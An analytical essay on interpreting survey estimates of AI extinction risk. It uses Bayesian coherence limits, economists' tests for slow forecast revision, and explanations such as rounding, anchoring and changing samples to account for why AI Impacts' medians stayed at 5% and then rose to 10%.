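Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to the subject in a May 2023 essay. In one of his examples, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. Someone who says 10% now but would say 50% after seeing the model they already expect is inconsistent.

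Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake. In an earlier report he had put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of suitably advanced AI by then at 65%. Even if all the risk came from such systems, his estimate of the risk once they existed would be only 5/65, or about 8%. He realized he expected to be more scared than that.

The rule applies to the average revision, so the direction of the next one can still be predictable. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. The passenger is 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there isn't, a sign after one mile will tell her so. She thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, which makes her risk of death 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and lower it to zero. She will probably become more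 worried, but only by two percentage points.

Because a probability can't go below zero, nobody can coherently give more than a 1/*x* chance to their estimate ever growing *x*-fold. Someone at 5% should think they have at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%.

### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, worked out how much a rational estimate should move in total, counting moves in both directions. They measure movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If an estimate goes from *p* to *q*, a little algebra gives

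(*q* − *p*)² − [ *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*) ] = (1 − 2*p*)(*q* − *p*)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages to zero because the expected value of *q* is *p*. So over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty.

No uncertainty is left when the question resolves, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty. For an initial estimate of 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A single move from 5% to 10% contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, one nineteenth of the expected total.

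Most of the total comes from the unlikely case in which the catastrophe happens. If a forecaster learns nothing until the end, her estimate has a 95% chance of dropping from 5% to zero, a movement of 0.0025, and a 5% chance of rising from 5% to 100%, a movement of 0.9025. The average is 0.0475, but 95% of the time she sees far less movement than that.

The typical size of a year's revision also depends on when the evidence arrives. If it arrives evenly, the expected movement per year is 0.0475 divided by the number of years until the question resolves, and the typical revision is the square root of that.

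| Years over which the evidence arrives | Expected movement per year | Typical yearly revision from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.0006 | 2.5 points |
| 18 | 0.0026 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 6.9 points |

A researcher who expects to learn the answer within 18 years, roughly the time to HLMI in the 2024 survey, should therefore revise their estimate much more than one who expects to learn it at the end of the century. But the evidence need not arrive evenly. Someone who thinks the danger of very advanced AI will become clear only when such AI is close can rationally stay at 5% for many years, so the unchanged median from 2016 to 2023 doesn't by itself show that researchers were irrational.

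The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* treats such an estimate as a random walk. If every step were one percentage point, each would add 0.0001 to the sum of squared changes, and a forecaster starting at 5% would take 475 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. One reader objected that there is no reason for beliefs about AI to follow a random walk. The objection is fair, and a forecaster who learns in a few large jumps could satisfy the same equation in very few steps.

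A single series of estimates that barely moves can't show that a forecaster updates too slowly. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. As the days pass without one, a rational observer's estimate that he will win rises from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing. A forecaster who ignores evidence also passes the test, because her estimates look like those of someone who never received any.

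The test needs a lot of data to be reliable. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 across all the questions in a dataset, which would take 1,200 revisions from 5% to 10%. They had enough data from a tournament in which more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have, given how much certainty the forecasters gained. But the forecasters could update whenever they liked, so this result is weak evidence about researchers who answer a survey once.

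We can set a similar limit for dates only if we also know how uncertain the forecaster is. A 13-year revision is large for someone who was sure of the date to within five years, but not for someone who was unsure by fifty. AI Impacts' combined HLMI forecast spans a very wide range of dates, so the size of the revision after 2022 is not evidence of overreaction.

### When a milestone arrives

Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AI reaches some milestone by 2030 and 3% if it doesn't, and gives the milestone a 30% chance. Her estimate now is

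0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 3% = 5.1%

If AI reaches the milestone and she learns nothing else important, she should raise her probability to 10%. If 2030 passes without the milestone, she should lower it to 3%. The table compares her with an expert who was nearly certain AI would reach the milestone and another who thinks the milestone hardly matters.

| | Risk with milestone | Risk without | Chance of milestone | Estimate now | Rise if AI reaches it |
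|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising and relevant | 10% | 3% | 30% | 5.1% | 4.9 points |
| Expected | 10% | 3% | 95% | 9.65% | 0.35 points |
| Barely relevant | 5.2% | 5% | 30% | 5.06% | 0.14 points |

An expert whose estimate stays the same after news about AI may have expected the news or thought it irrelevant. Other news may have offset it, for instance if governments passed strict safety laws in the same year. The expert may also have ignored the news.

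An expert can explain an unchanged 5% probability of catastrophe by saying she was already 95% sure the milestone would be reached, but only if she didn't think reaching it would make catastrophe much more likely. Her earlier probability of catastrophe given the milestone can have been at most 5%/0.95, or about 5.3%.

AI Impacts' respondents probably did not expect all the progress they saw between 2022 and 2023, since their HLMI date moved 13 years earlier. Irrelevance, offsetting news and inattention are therefore more likely explanations for the unchanged 5%. Someone who doesn't think earlier arrival is more dangerous could reasonably treat the progress as irrelevant to risk, but LEAP's experts could hardly do so, because they gave a much higher risk for rapid progress than for slow. Offsetting news is also plausible, since growing public concern made some participants in the 2023 adversarial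 collaboration more hopeful.

Conditional answers are only as reliable as people's ability to predict their own reactions. Carlsmith warns that people may understate how much a future system would worry them because it still feels unreal. The biosecurity experts seem to have overstated their reaction when they predicted a fivefold rise. I would trust a conditional forecast more if it came from people who had already seen one of their own tested.

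### Tests for slow revision

Economists have long had the same worry about forecasts of inflation and growth, and they have developed two main tests.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, studied successive forecasts of the same event. If a forecaster uses everything she knows, her last revision shouldn't help anyone predict her next one. If she raises her estimate in March and will predictably raise it again in June, she should have made the whole change in March. Nordhaus ran 51 tests on economic, energy and oil-price forecasts, and in 50 of them successive revisions tended to go in the same direction. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 revisions by major forecasters and concluded that they adjusted slowly to shocks and seemed to dislike large, rapid changes.

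Nordhaus's test doesn't require anyone to know the outcome, so in principle it works for extinction, but it needs many revisions of the same forecast. *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, covered seven events, typically with 23 monthly forecasts of each. The general extinction question has had three waves, which give two revisions and so only one pair of revisions to compare. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed that researchers can pool several events when they have few forecasts of each. LEAP could eventually do this if it repeats enough of its questions.

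When each wave has new respondents, sampling error can hide a real tendency to revise too slowly. If one sample happens to be unusually worried, the figure goes up in that wave and back down in the next, so successive revisions tend to go in opposite directions.

The second test compares revisions with errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, start from a simple model in which a share λ of forecasters keep their old forecast each quarter while everyone else switches to the best available one. If *F* is the average forecast and *E* the best available one, then

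*Fₜ* = (1 − λ) *Eₜ* + λ *Fₜ₋₁*

and rearranging gives

*Eₜ* − *Fₜ* = [ λ / (1 − λ) ] × ( *Fₜ* − *Fₜ₋₁* )

The outcome differs from *E* only by an error nobody could have predicted. So if forecasters are slow to absorb news and their average forecast has just risen, the outcome will on average be higher than the new forecast. Researchers can estimate the coefficient λ/(1 − λ) by regressing forecast errors on forecast revisions. A coefficient of zero means that forecasters absorb news immediately, and a positive one means that they are slow.

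In the working-paper version, Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010) estimate a coefficient of 1.23 (standard error 0.50) for American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. That makes λ about 0.55, which means a forecaster takes in new information every six to seven months. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that professionals ignore the news for that long. They note that forecasters who dislike contradicting what they told their clients last quarter would produce the same pattern. Baley and Turen (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, likewise argue that reported inflation forecasts can differ from beliefs, since the forecasts stay the same for a time and then change a lot.

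Extinction estimates can never provide the errors this test needs. The general extinction question has no deadline, so it can resolve to "yes" but never to "no". Adding a deadline would not fully solve this, because only survivors could calculate the errors. They could score only forecasts of extinctions that didn't happen, so their data would include every forecast that was too high and none that were too low.

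The same test does work on questions that resolve soon, such as LEAP's forecasts of benchmark scores, provided the panel forecasts each score more than once. A positive coefficient would show that experts are slow to take in progress in AI capabilities, but not that they are slow to take in what that progress implies for risk, which is a separate step and the relevant one here.

### Why a group can break the rules

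The average estimate can move predictably even if every expert revises perfectly. Suppose ten experts all give a probability of 5%, and a new finding would raise the estimate of anyone who hears of it to 10%. Four experts hear of it this year and the other six next year. The six aren't irrational for staying at 5% this year, since they can't respond to a finding they don't know about. But the mean rises from 5% to 7% in the first year and to 10% in the second, and an outsider who knew how the news was spreading could have predicted the second rise. The median stays at 5% in the first year and rises to 10% in the second.

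A median can also drift predictably when all the experts get new evidence at the same time. Suppose many experts each estimate 5% and are each about to get a separate piece of evidence. Each estimate has an 80% chance of falling to 3% and a 20% chance of rising to 13%, which averages 5%, so each expert is coherent. Most estimates will usually fall, which moves the median to 3%, while the mean stays close to 5%. Every expert could have predicted the fall in the median without having a reason to change their own estimate in advance.

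Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, report that individual professional economic forecasters typically overreact to news, while their average forecast underreacts. Jeff Fuhrer of the Boston Fed, however, found that individuals underreact too, in two surveys of professionals and one of consumers. The strength of the news may explain part of this conflict. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in experiments and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI researchers are similar, they may overreact to an ordinary model release and underreact to something as informative as GPT-4.

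AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each survey, so neither the unchanged 5% nor the jump to 10% can show that any researcher was irrational.

### Extrapolating a run of revisions

The forum post *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* explains why people whose estimates keep moving in one direction can be wrong to skip ahead to where the trend is going. AI Impacts' HLMI date has moved earlier three times in a row, and many people have become steadily more worried about AI over the years. Suppose someone believes that AI will end in catastrophe unless researchers find a way to make it safe, which they could do at any time. Each month without a solution makes catastrophe slightly more likely, so her estimate rises a little. A solution would lower it sharply. The frequent small rises and the rare large fall balance on average, so she has no reason to raise her estimate in advance.

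A person should change her estimate all at once if it relied on a single obstacle that is now gone. If she thought AI was safe because it couldn't plan, and it now plans well, her argument has failed, and small concessions only delay admitting it. In other cases she should move her estimate back. A reader of the post describes someone who hears one person after another announce that they now believe something, and who moves a little closer to that belief each time. If the same evidence persuaded all of them, she has counted it many times and may already have moved too far.

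Coibion and Gorodnichenko's equation corrects a group average by adding the last revision, multiplied by the coefficient, to the latest figure. With the inflation forecasters' coefficient of 1.23, the HLMI date would move from 2042 to about 2036, and the mean extinction estimate would rise from 18.3% to about 21%. But that coefficient is for quarterly forecasts, and most forecasters who update at that pace would have caught up over the 14 months between AI Impacts' last two waves. If news arrives evenly, the coefficient falls to about 0.2, and the correction is one year for HLMI and less than half a percentage point for extinction.

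The smaller correction seems the better starting point, though nobody has measured how quickly AI researchers update. Economists' own estimates also change over time. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (Frydman and Stillwagon, 2021) found this in the coefficients for individual forecasters, and *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports the same for the average forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found almost no delay in updating after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which every forecaster noticed at once. ChatGPT may have been a similar event for AI researchers. If so, the large revision of 2023 was already complete and left nothing to extrapolate.

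### Updating an old estimate

The latest AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, so anyone using them in late 2026 has to decide how much to adjust for nearly two years of progress. If a respondent gave catastrophe a probability *p* and the progress since then a probability *c*, her estimate after seeing that progress can be at most *p*/*c*. For a respondent who said 10%, this gives the following limits.

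| Chance she gave to the progress since 2024 | Highest coherent estimate now |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |

She would reach these limits only if she had seen no risk without the progress. If she gave the progress a 50% chance and thought the risk would be 8% without it, her estimate now should be 12%, because 8% and 12% average to her original 10%. A forecaster who thinks the respondents were only mildly surprised should therefore adjust the 10% by a few points. To justify doubling it, a forecaster would have to argue that the respondents were very surprised or that their original estimate was wrong.

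The original estimate may well have been wrong. Carlsmith warns against defending an old number to stay consistent, and recommends that people who find they estimated 0.1% for bad reasons just say "oops". The limits in the table apply to someone who still stands by her 2024 reasoning.

The size of the adjustment also depends on what the forecaster is trying to predict. An estimate of the risk itself should reflect all relevant news since December 2024, whether or not respondents have noticed it. A prediction of AI Impacts' next median should reflect only the news that respondents will have taken in, and should allow for the many who will answer 10% regardless of the news.

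## Genuine stability, anchoring, rounding or a changing sample

People who give the same estimate in two surveys may have learned nothing that should change it. They may also be staying close to a number they saw somewhere, or rounding two slightly different estimates to the same figure. When each survey draws new respondents, the median can stay the same while opinion changes, if the new respondents differ from the people they replace. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but each can be partly tested against the survey data.

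### Genuine stability

If experts' views really didn't change, the median, the mean, and the shares of high and low answers should all stay the same, and people surveyed twice should give the same answers both times. Experts could reasonably keep the same views while AI advances if they had expected the progress, or if better safety work offset the added danger.

Some people did expect it. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI compared 421 people's forecasts with what happened.

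| Benchmark | Best score when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

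The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. Part of the FrontierMath gain was already public when some forecasters made their predictions, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24%. To forecast the result correctly, anyone who knew that had to predict a further rise of 17 points rather than 39.

These forecasters differed greatly from AI Impacts' respondents, though. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Three quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI more than a 10% chance, while only 37.8% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave them at least 10%. So the people who expected the progress were also far more worried, which makes sense if they thought it dangerous, because their estimates already included it. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% can consistently say she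 expected the progress only if she thinks it adds little danger.

Some people correctly predict AI benchmark scores but consider them a poor guide to when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for roughly this reason that HLMI is decades away. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

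The median forecaster in this group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it later did. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters underestimated how much AI could help non-experts make such weapons. However, the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from using AI.

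Surprise better describes AI Impacts' respondents, since their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. There is also little sign that safety work offset the danger. If respondents thought it had kept pace, fewer should want more of it, but the share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

The distribution of answers to the outcome question also changed. The share of very high answers tripled between 2016 and 2022, and the people Zhang and colleagues re-interviewed in 2019 had changed their individual answers a lot. Answers to the general extinction question look steadier from 2022 to 2023, but so few people answered it in 2022 that a fairly large change could have gone unnoticed.

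### Anchoring on numbers in view

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiments in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

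People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. In another experiment, students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, but 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upwards from the result, but not nearly enough.

The wheel experiment gives a rough measure of how strong anchoring is. A 55-point difference between the anchors moved the median by 20 points, or 36% of the difference. If AI researchers were equally susceptible, seeing 10% in the news instead of 5% would raise a typical estimate by less than two points.

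AI researchers don't seem to have copied earlier medians much. The 2016 median of 5% can't have come from an earlier AI Impacts survey, because there were none. If later respondents had anchored on the published 5%, the effect should be strongest among people who follow the subject. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%, and those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. The 2024 respondents gave a median of 10%, although three earlier published medians were 5%.

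The question itself is a more likely source of anchors. In a 2023 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median was 5% among people who answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million among people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

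The second figure is 750,000 times smaller. In log-odds the difference is 13.6, about 18 times the rise from 5% to 10% in the AI Impacts surveys. But the institute changed two things at once. The examples may have worked as anchors, or the "1 in X" form may have made it easier to write a tiny number. Testing each change separately would show which mattered more.

Grace doubts that the result undermines her surveys. She says a respondent who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. That is a good answer to the charge that people misreport a number they have in mind, but it is less convincing against anchoring, where people have no number in mind until the question suggests a scale. Her stronger argument is that if people, on reflection, believed the probabilities were tiny, those who had thought most about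 AI should give lower estimates, and they don't. She adds that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated the finding.

AI Impacts has asked for percentages in every survey, so the answer format can't explain why the median rose in 2024. It might explain why the median is 5% or 10% instead of something far smaller.

Starting figures on a survey form can have a milder effect. AI Digest told its forecasters that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters multiplied the figure they saw by two or three. Tripling the newer figure instead would have raised a forecast by about $5 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was $14 billion too low, so the outdated figure can account for perhaps a third of the error.

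### Language models and the 10% figure

Large language models give answers that look much more like repetitions of published figures. In November 2026 Kauk put AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word, to 241 models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times and gave a short explanation. The median answer was 10.0%, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

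| Answers to the same question | 241 language models, 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect what people have written about the risk. Many of the models could not have taken their 10% from the latest AI Impacts survey, because half of them came out before 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published that survey's 10% result. Newer models did not give higher estimates. The earlier models' answers could reflect the 10% median for the loss-of-control question, which AI Impacts had published in 2022, or the estimates of well-known individuals.

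More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, so copying a single figure doesn't fully explain the estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published figures out of the training data.

The study can't show that human experts anchor on published figures. If anything, the comparison suggests that they anchor much less, because a group that relied heavily on the same few numbers would not give answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

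News coverage could now anchor experts to a figure of 10%. The figure was widely reported in September 2026, in headlines such as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), after Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The same week, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hinton may well have reached 10% by himself, but someone who has no method for estimating the risk is susceptible to anchoring by a number that sounds reasonable.

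Researchers who answer the next AI Impacts survey will probably have seen these reports. If the median is 10% again, the result won't show whether they believe that figure or are repeating it because they have heard it often.

### Rounding

The quartiles that Hanania quotes from the 2024 survey are 1%, 10% and 25%, all of them round numbers. Rounding predicts that a median will stay still for a long time and then jump, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose each person has an underlying estimate *x* and reports *r*(*x*), the nearest number on the list 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%. A higher estimate never leads to a lower answer, so rounding doesn't change the order of the respondents, and the person in the middle stays in the middle:

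median of *r*(*x*) = *r*(median of *x*)

The published median is the underlying median after rounding. Any underlying value between 3.5% and 7.5% becomes 5%, and any value between 7.5% and 17.5% becomes 10%.

Imagine that the underlying median was 3.9% in 2016 and rose by half a percentage point a year.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying median | 3.9% | 6.9% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
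| Published median | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

These invented researchers changed their views at a constant rate for eight years. Their published medians exactly match AI Impacts' headline figures, and a newspaper would have reported that the median stayed the same for seven years and then doubled.

The real data don't show the steady rise in the example. On the outcome question, the share of people giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. But rounding would hide a fall and a recovery just as well as a slow climb. It explains why the median would be the last figure to show a change in opinion, but not why opinion changed or stayed the same.

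Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the extinction question doubled, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Rounding would explain this very well. Rounding up and rounding down partly cancel in a mean, so the mean should change gradually while the median jumps.

The same reasoning helps explain why the HLMI dates move much more readily. Researchers round their dates too, but the published date comes from combining the curves fitted to each researcher's answers, as Adamczewski describes, so it can fall in any year even though it is based on thousands of round answers.

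AI Impacts could locate the underlying median more precisely by asking some respondents whether the risk is above or below 7%. But mentioning 7% could anchor their answers, as the number on the wheel did in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

### A changing sample

If a median is stable or changes because of who responded, the result should change when researchers compare the same kinds of people or reweight the sample to match the population. AI Impacts has made some of these checks. Adding four publication venues in 2023 had no notable effect on opinion, and that year's median is still 5% when everyone who had thought at least moderately about the subject is left out.

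Reweighting by sex would change little. Women answered the 2023 survey at about two thirds of the overall rate, according to AI Impacts, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. About one in ten of the researchers invited were women, so weighting them by that share would shift about 3.4% of the total weight from men to women. If response rates were similar in 2024, this would pull that year's median below 10% only if women were at least about 30 percentage points less likely than men to answer 10% or more. Researchers educated in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their response rate would push the median up.

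Opinions are harder to correct for. AI Impacts describes the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so that worried people have no special reason to accept. In 2024 it also sent a link to people who declined so they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. So at least some people decline because of their views, but 12 answers out of tens of thousands of refusals are too few to estimate how many.

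Grace calculates that if the least worried 5% of participants dropped out of the 2023 survey and another 5% skipped the extinction question, putting them back would still leave the median at 5%. The 2024 median of 10% is less secure, because 51% of answers were 10% or more. Adding back a missing 5% of unworried people would cut that share to about 48%, and the median would fall back to 5%. It is therefore much safer to claim that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% risk than to claim that the typical researcher sees a 10% risk.

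The largest known gap in the sample is staff at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several personal estimates of the risk of extinction. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50%, without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates answer different questions, and AI Impacts asks neither of them.

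They also come from people who chose to speak. Irving is one of 12 current and former employees whom the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed on video. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, Palisade found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are weak evidence of what a typical engineer at these companies believes.

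The possible effect of the missing staff is easier to calculate. In 2023, 47% of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question gave at least 10%. About 80 more respondents would have raised the median to 10% if all of them had given at least 10%, or about 160 if three quarters had, roughly the share among AI Digest's forecasters. Both numbers are small given the size of the companies. Raising the 2024 median to 25% would have taken more than 700 respondents who all gave at least 25%, in addition to the 1,489 who answered. Better coverage of the companies could plausibly have moved the median from 5% to 10% a year earlier, but it probably wouldn't bring the median close to Irving's figure.

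If company researchers are more worried than researchers elsewhere, their gradual disappearance from the sample would have lowered the median, so it can't have caused the rise in 2024. But the possible bias doesn't all run in one direction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

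### Whether the numbers carry any information

All four explanations assume that an estimate of extinction risk is meaningful. Grace's main evidence for this is that differently worded questions got similar answers. In 2023, the medians for four questions about extinction or something comparable were 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%.

Rounding makes this agreement less impressive, because quite different sets of answers can share a median of 5%. The share of people giving at least 10% ranged from 37.8% to 51.4% across the four wordings. That range is still fairly narrow, and it supports the claim that a large part of the field sees a serious risk. But all four questions ask for percentages, so they don't test the effect of changing the format, which was large in the 2023 experiment.

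The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that people who forecast extinction have no special knowledge of it, and that a number is not authoritative merely because an expert chose it. If someone announced an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, they note, any sensible listener would ask for evidence. They accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, if there were good grounds for the figure.

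Grace partly agrees. She writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. But she thinks even guesses are informative here, because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried, and the surveys show that this is false. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that decides against regulating AI is betting that the risk is low, whether or not it writes down a number.

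Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree that the two bets need equally little support. They hold that a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models openly, which would require companies and users to give up real benefits because of a speculative risk.

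Much of the disagreement is therefore about how the surveys should be used. They are good evidence that many researchers are worried, which is enough to justify investigating the risk, but poor evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 1%. A policy that is worthwhile at 10% but not at 1% needs better support than a survey median.

If the critics are right that experts' estimates were never based on AI capabilities, we should expect the median to stay the same when capabilities change. The LEAP panel's answers are evidence against the strongest form of this view. Its experts gave a risk of catastrophe by 2100 five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, and explained why. They evidently connect capabilities with danger when a question prompts them to, but respondents who are asked the extinction question on its own may not think about the pace of progress at all.

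### Which explanation fits which figure

| Figure | Explanation the data favour | What they can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome median, 5% from 2016 to 2023 | Rounding, which hid changes in both directions | Some of those changes came from new respondents |
| General extinction median, 5% in 2022 and 2023 | None, because too few people answered in 2022 | Genuine stability, or a change hidden by rounding |
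| General extinction median, 10% in 2024 | A modest rise in worry, enlarged by rounding | A change in who replied |
| HLMI date, almost unchanged from 2016 to 2022 | None clearly | Genuine stability, or changes of mind and of sample that cancelled out |
| HLMI date, 18 years earlier from 2022 to 2024 | A real change of opinion | A small contribution from new respondents |

Anchoring on published medians doesn't appear in the table because the figures can be explained without it. Anchoring on one's own earlier answer can't matter much in the AI Impacts surveys, since most respondents are new each time. It matters more for a panel such as LEAP.

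A real change of opinion and a change in who replied are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either would move the mean, the median and the share of high answers together. Re-contacting the 2023 and 2024 respondents would make it much easier to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues re-contacted the 2016 respondents in 2019.

Testing for anchoring would require an experiment. AI Impacts could show the 10% median to a random half of its next sample before asking the extinction question, then compare the two halves' answers. The difference would probably understate the effect of anchoring, because many people in both halves will have already seen the figure, and more will have seen it the longer it stays in the headlines.
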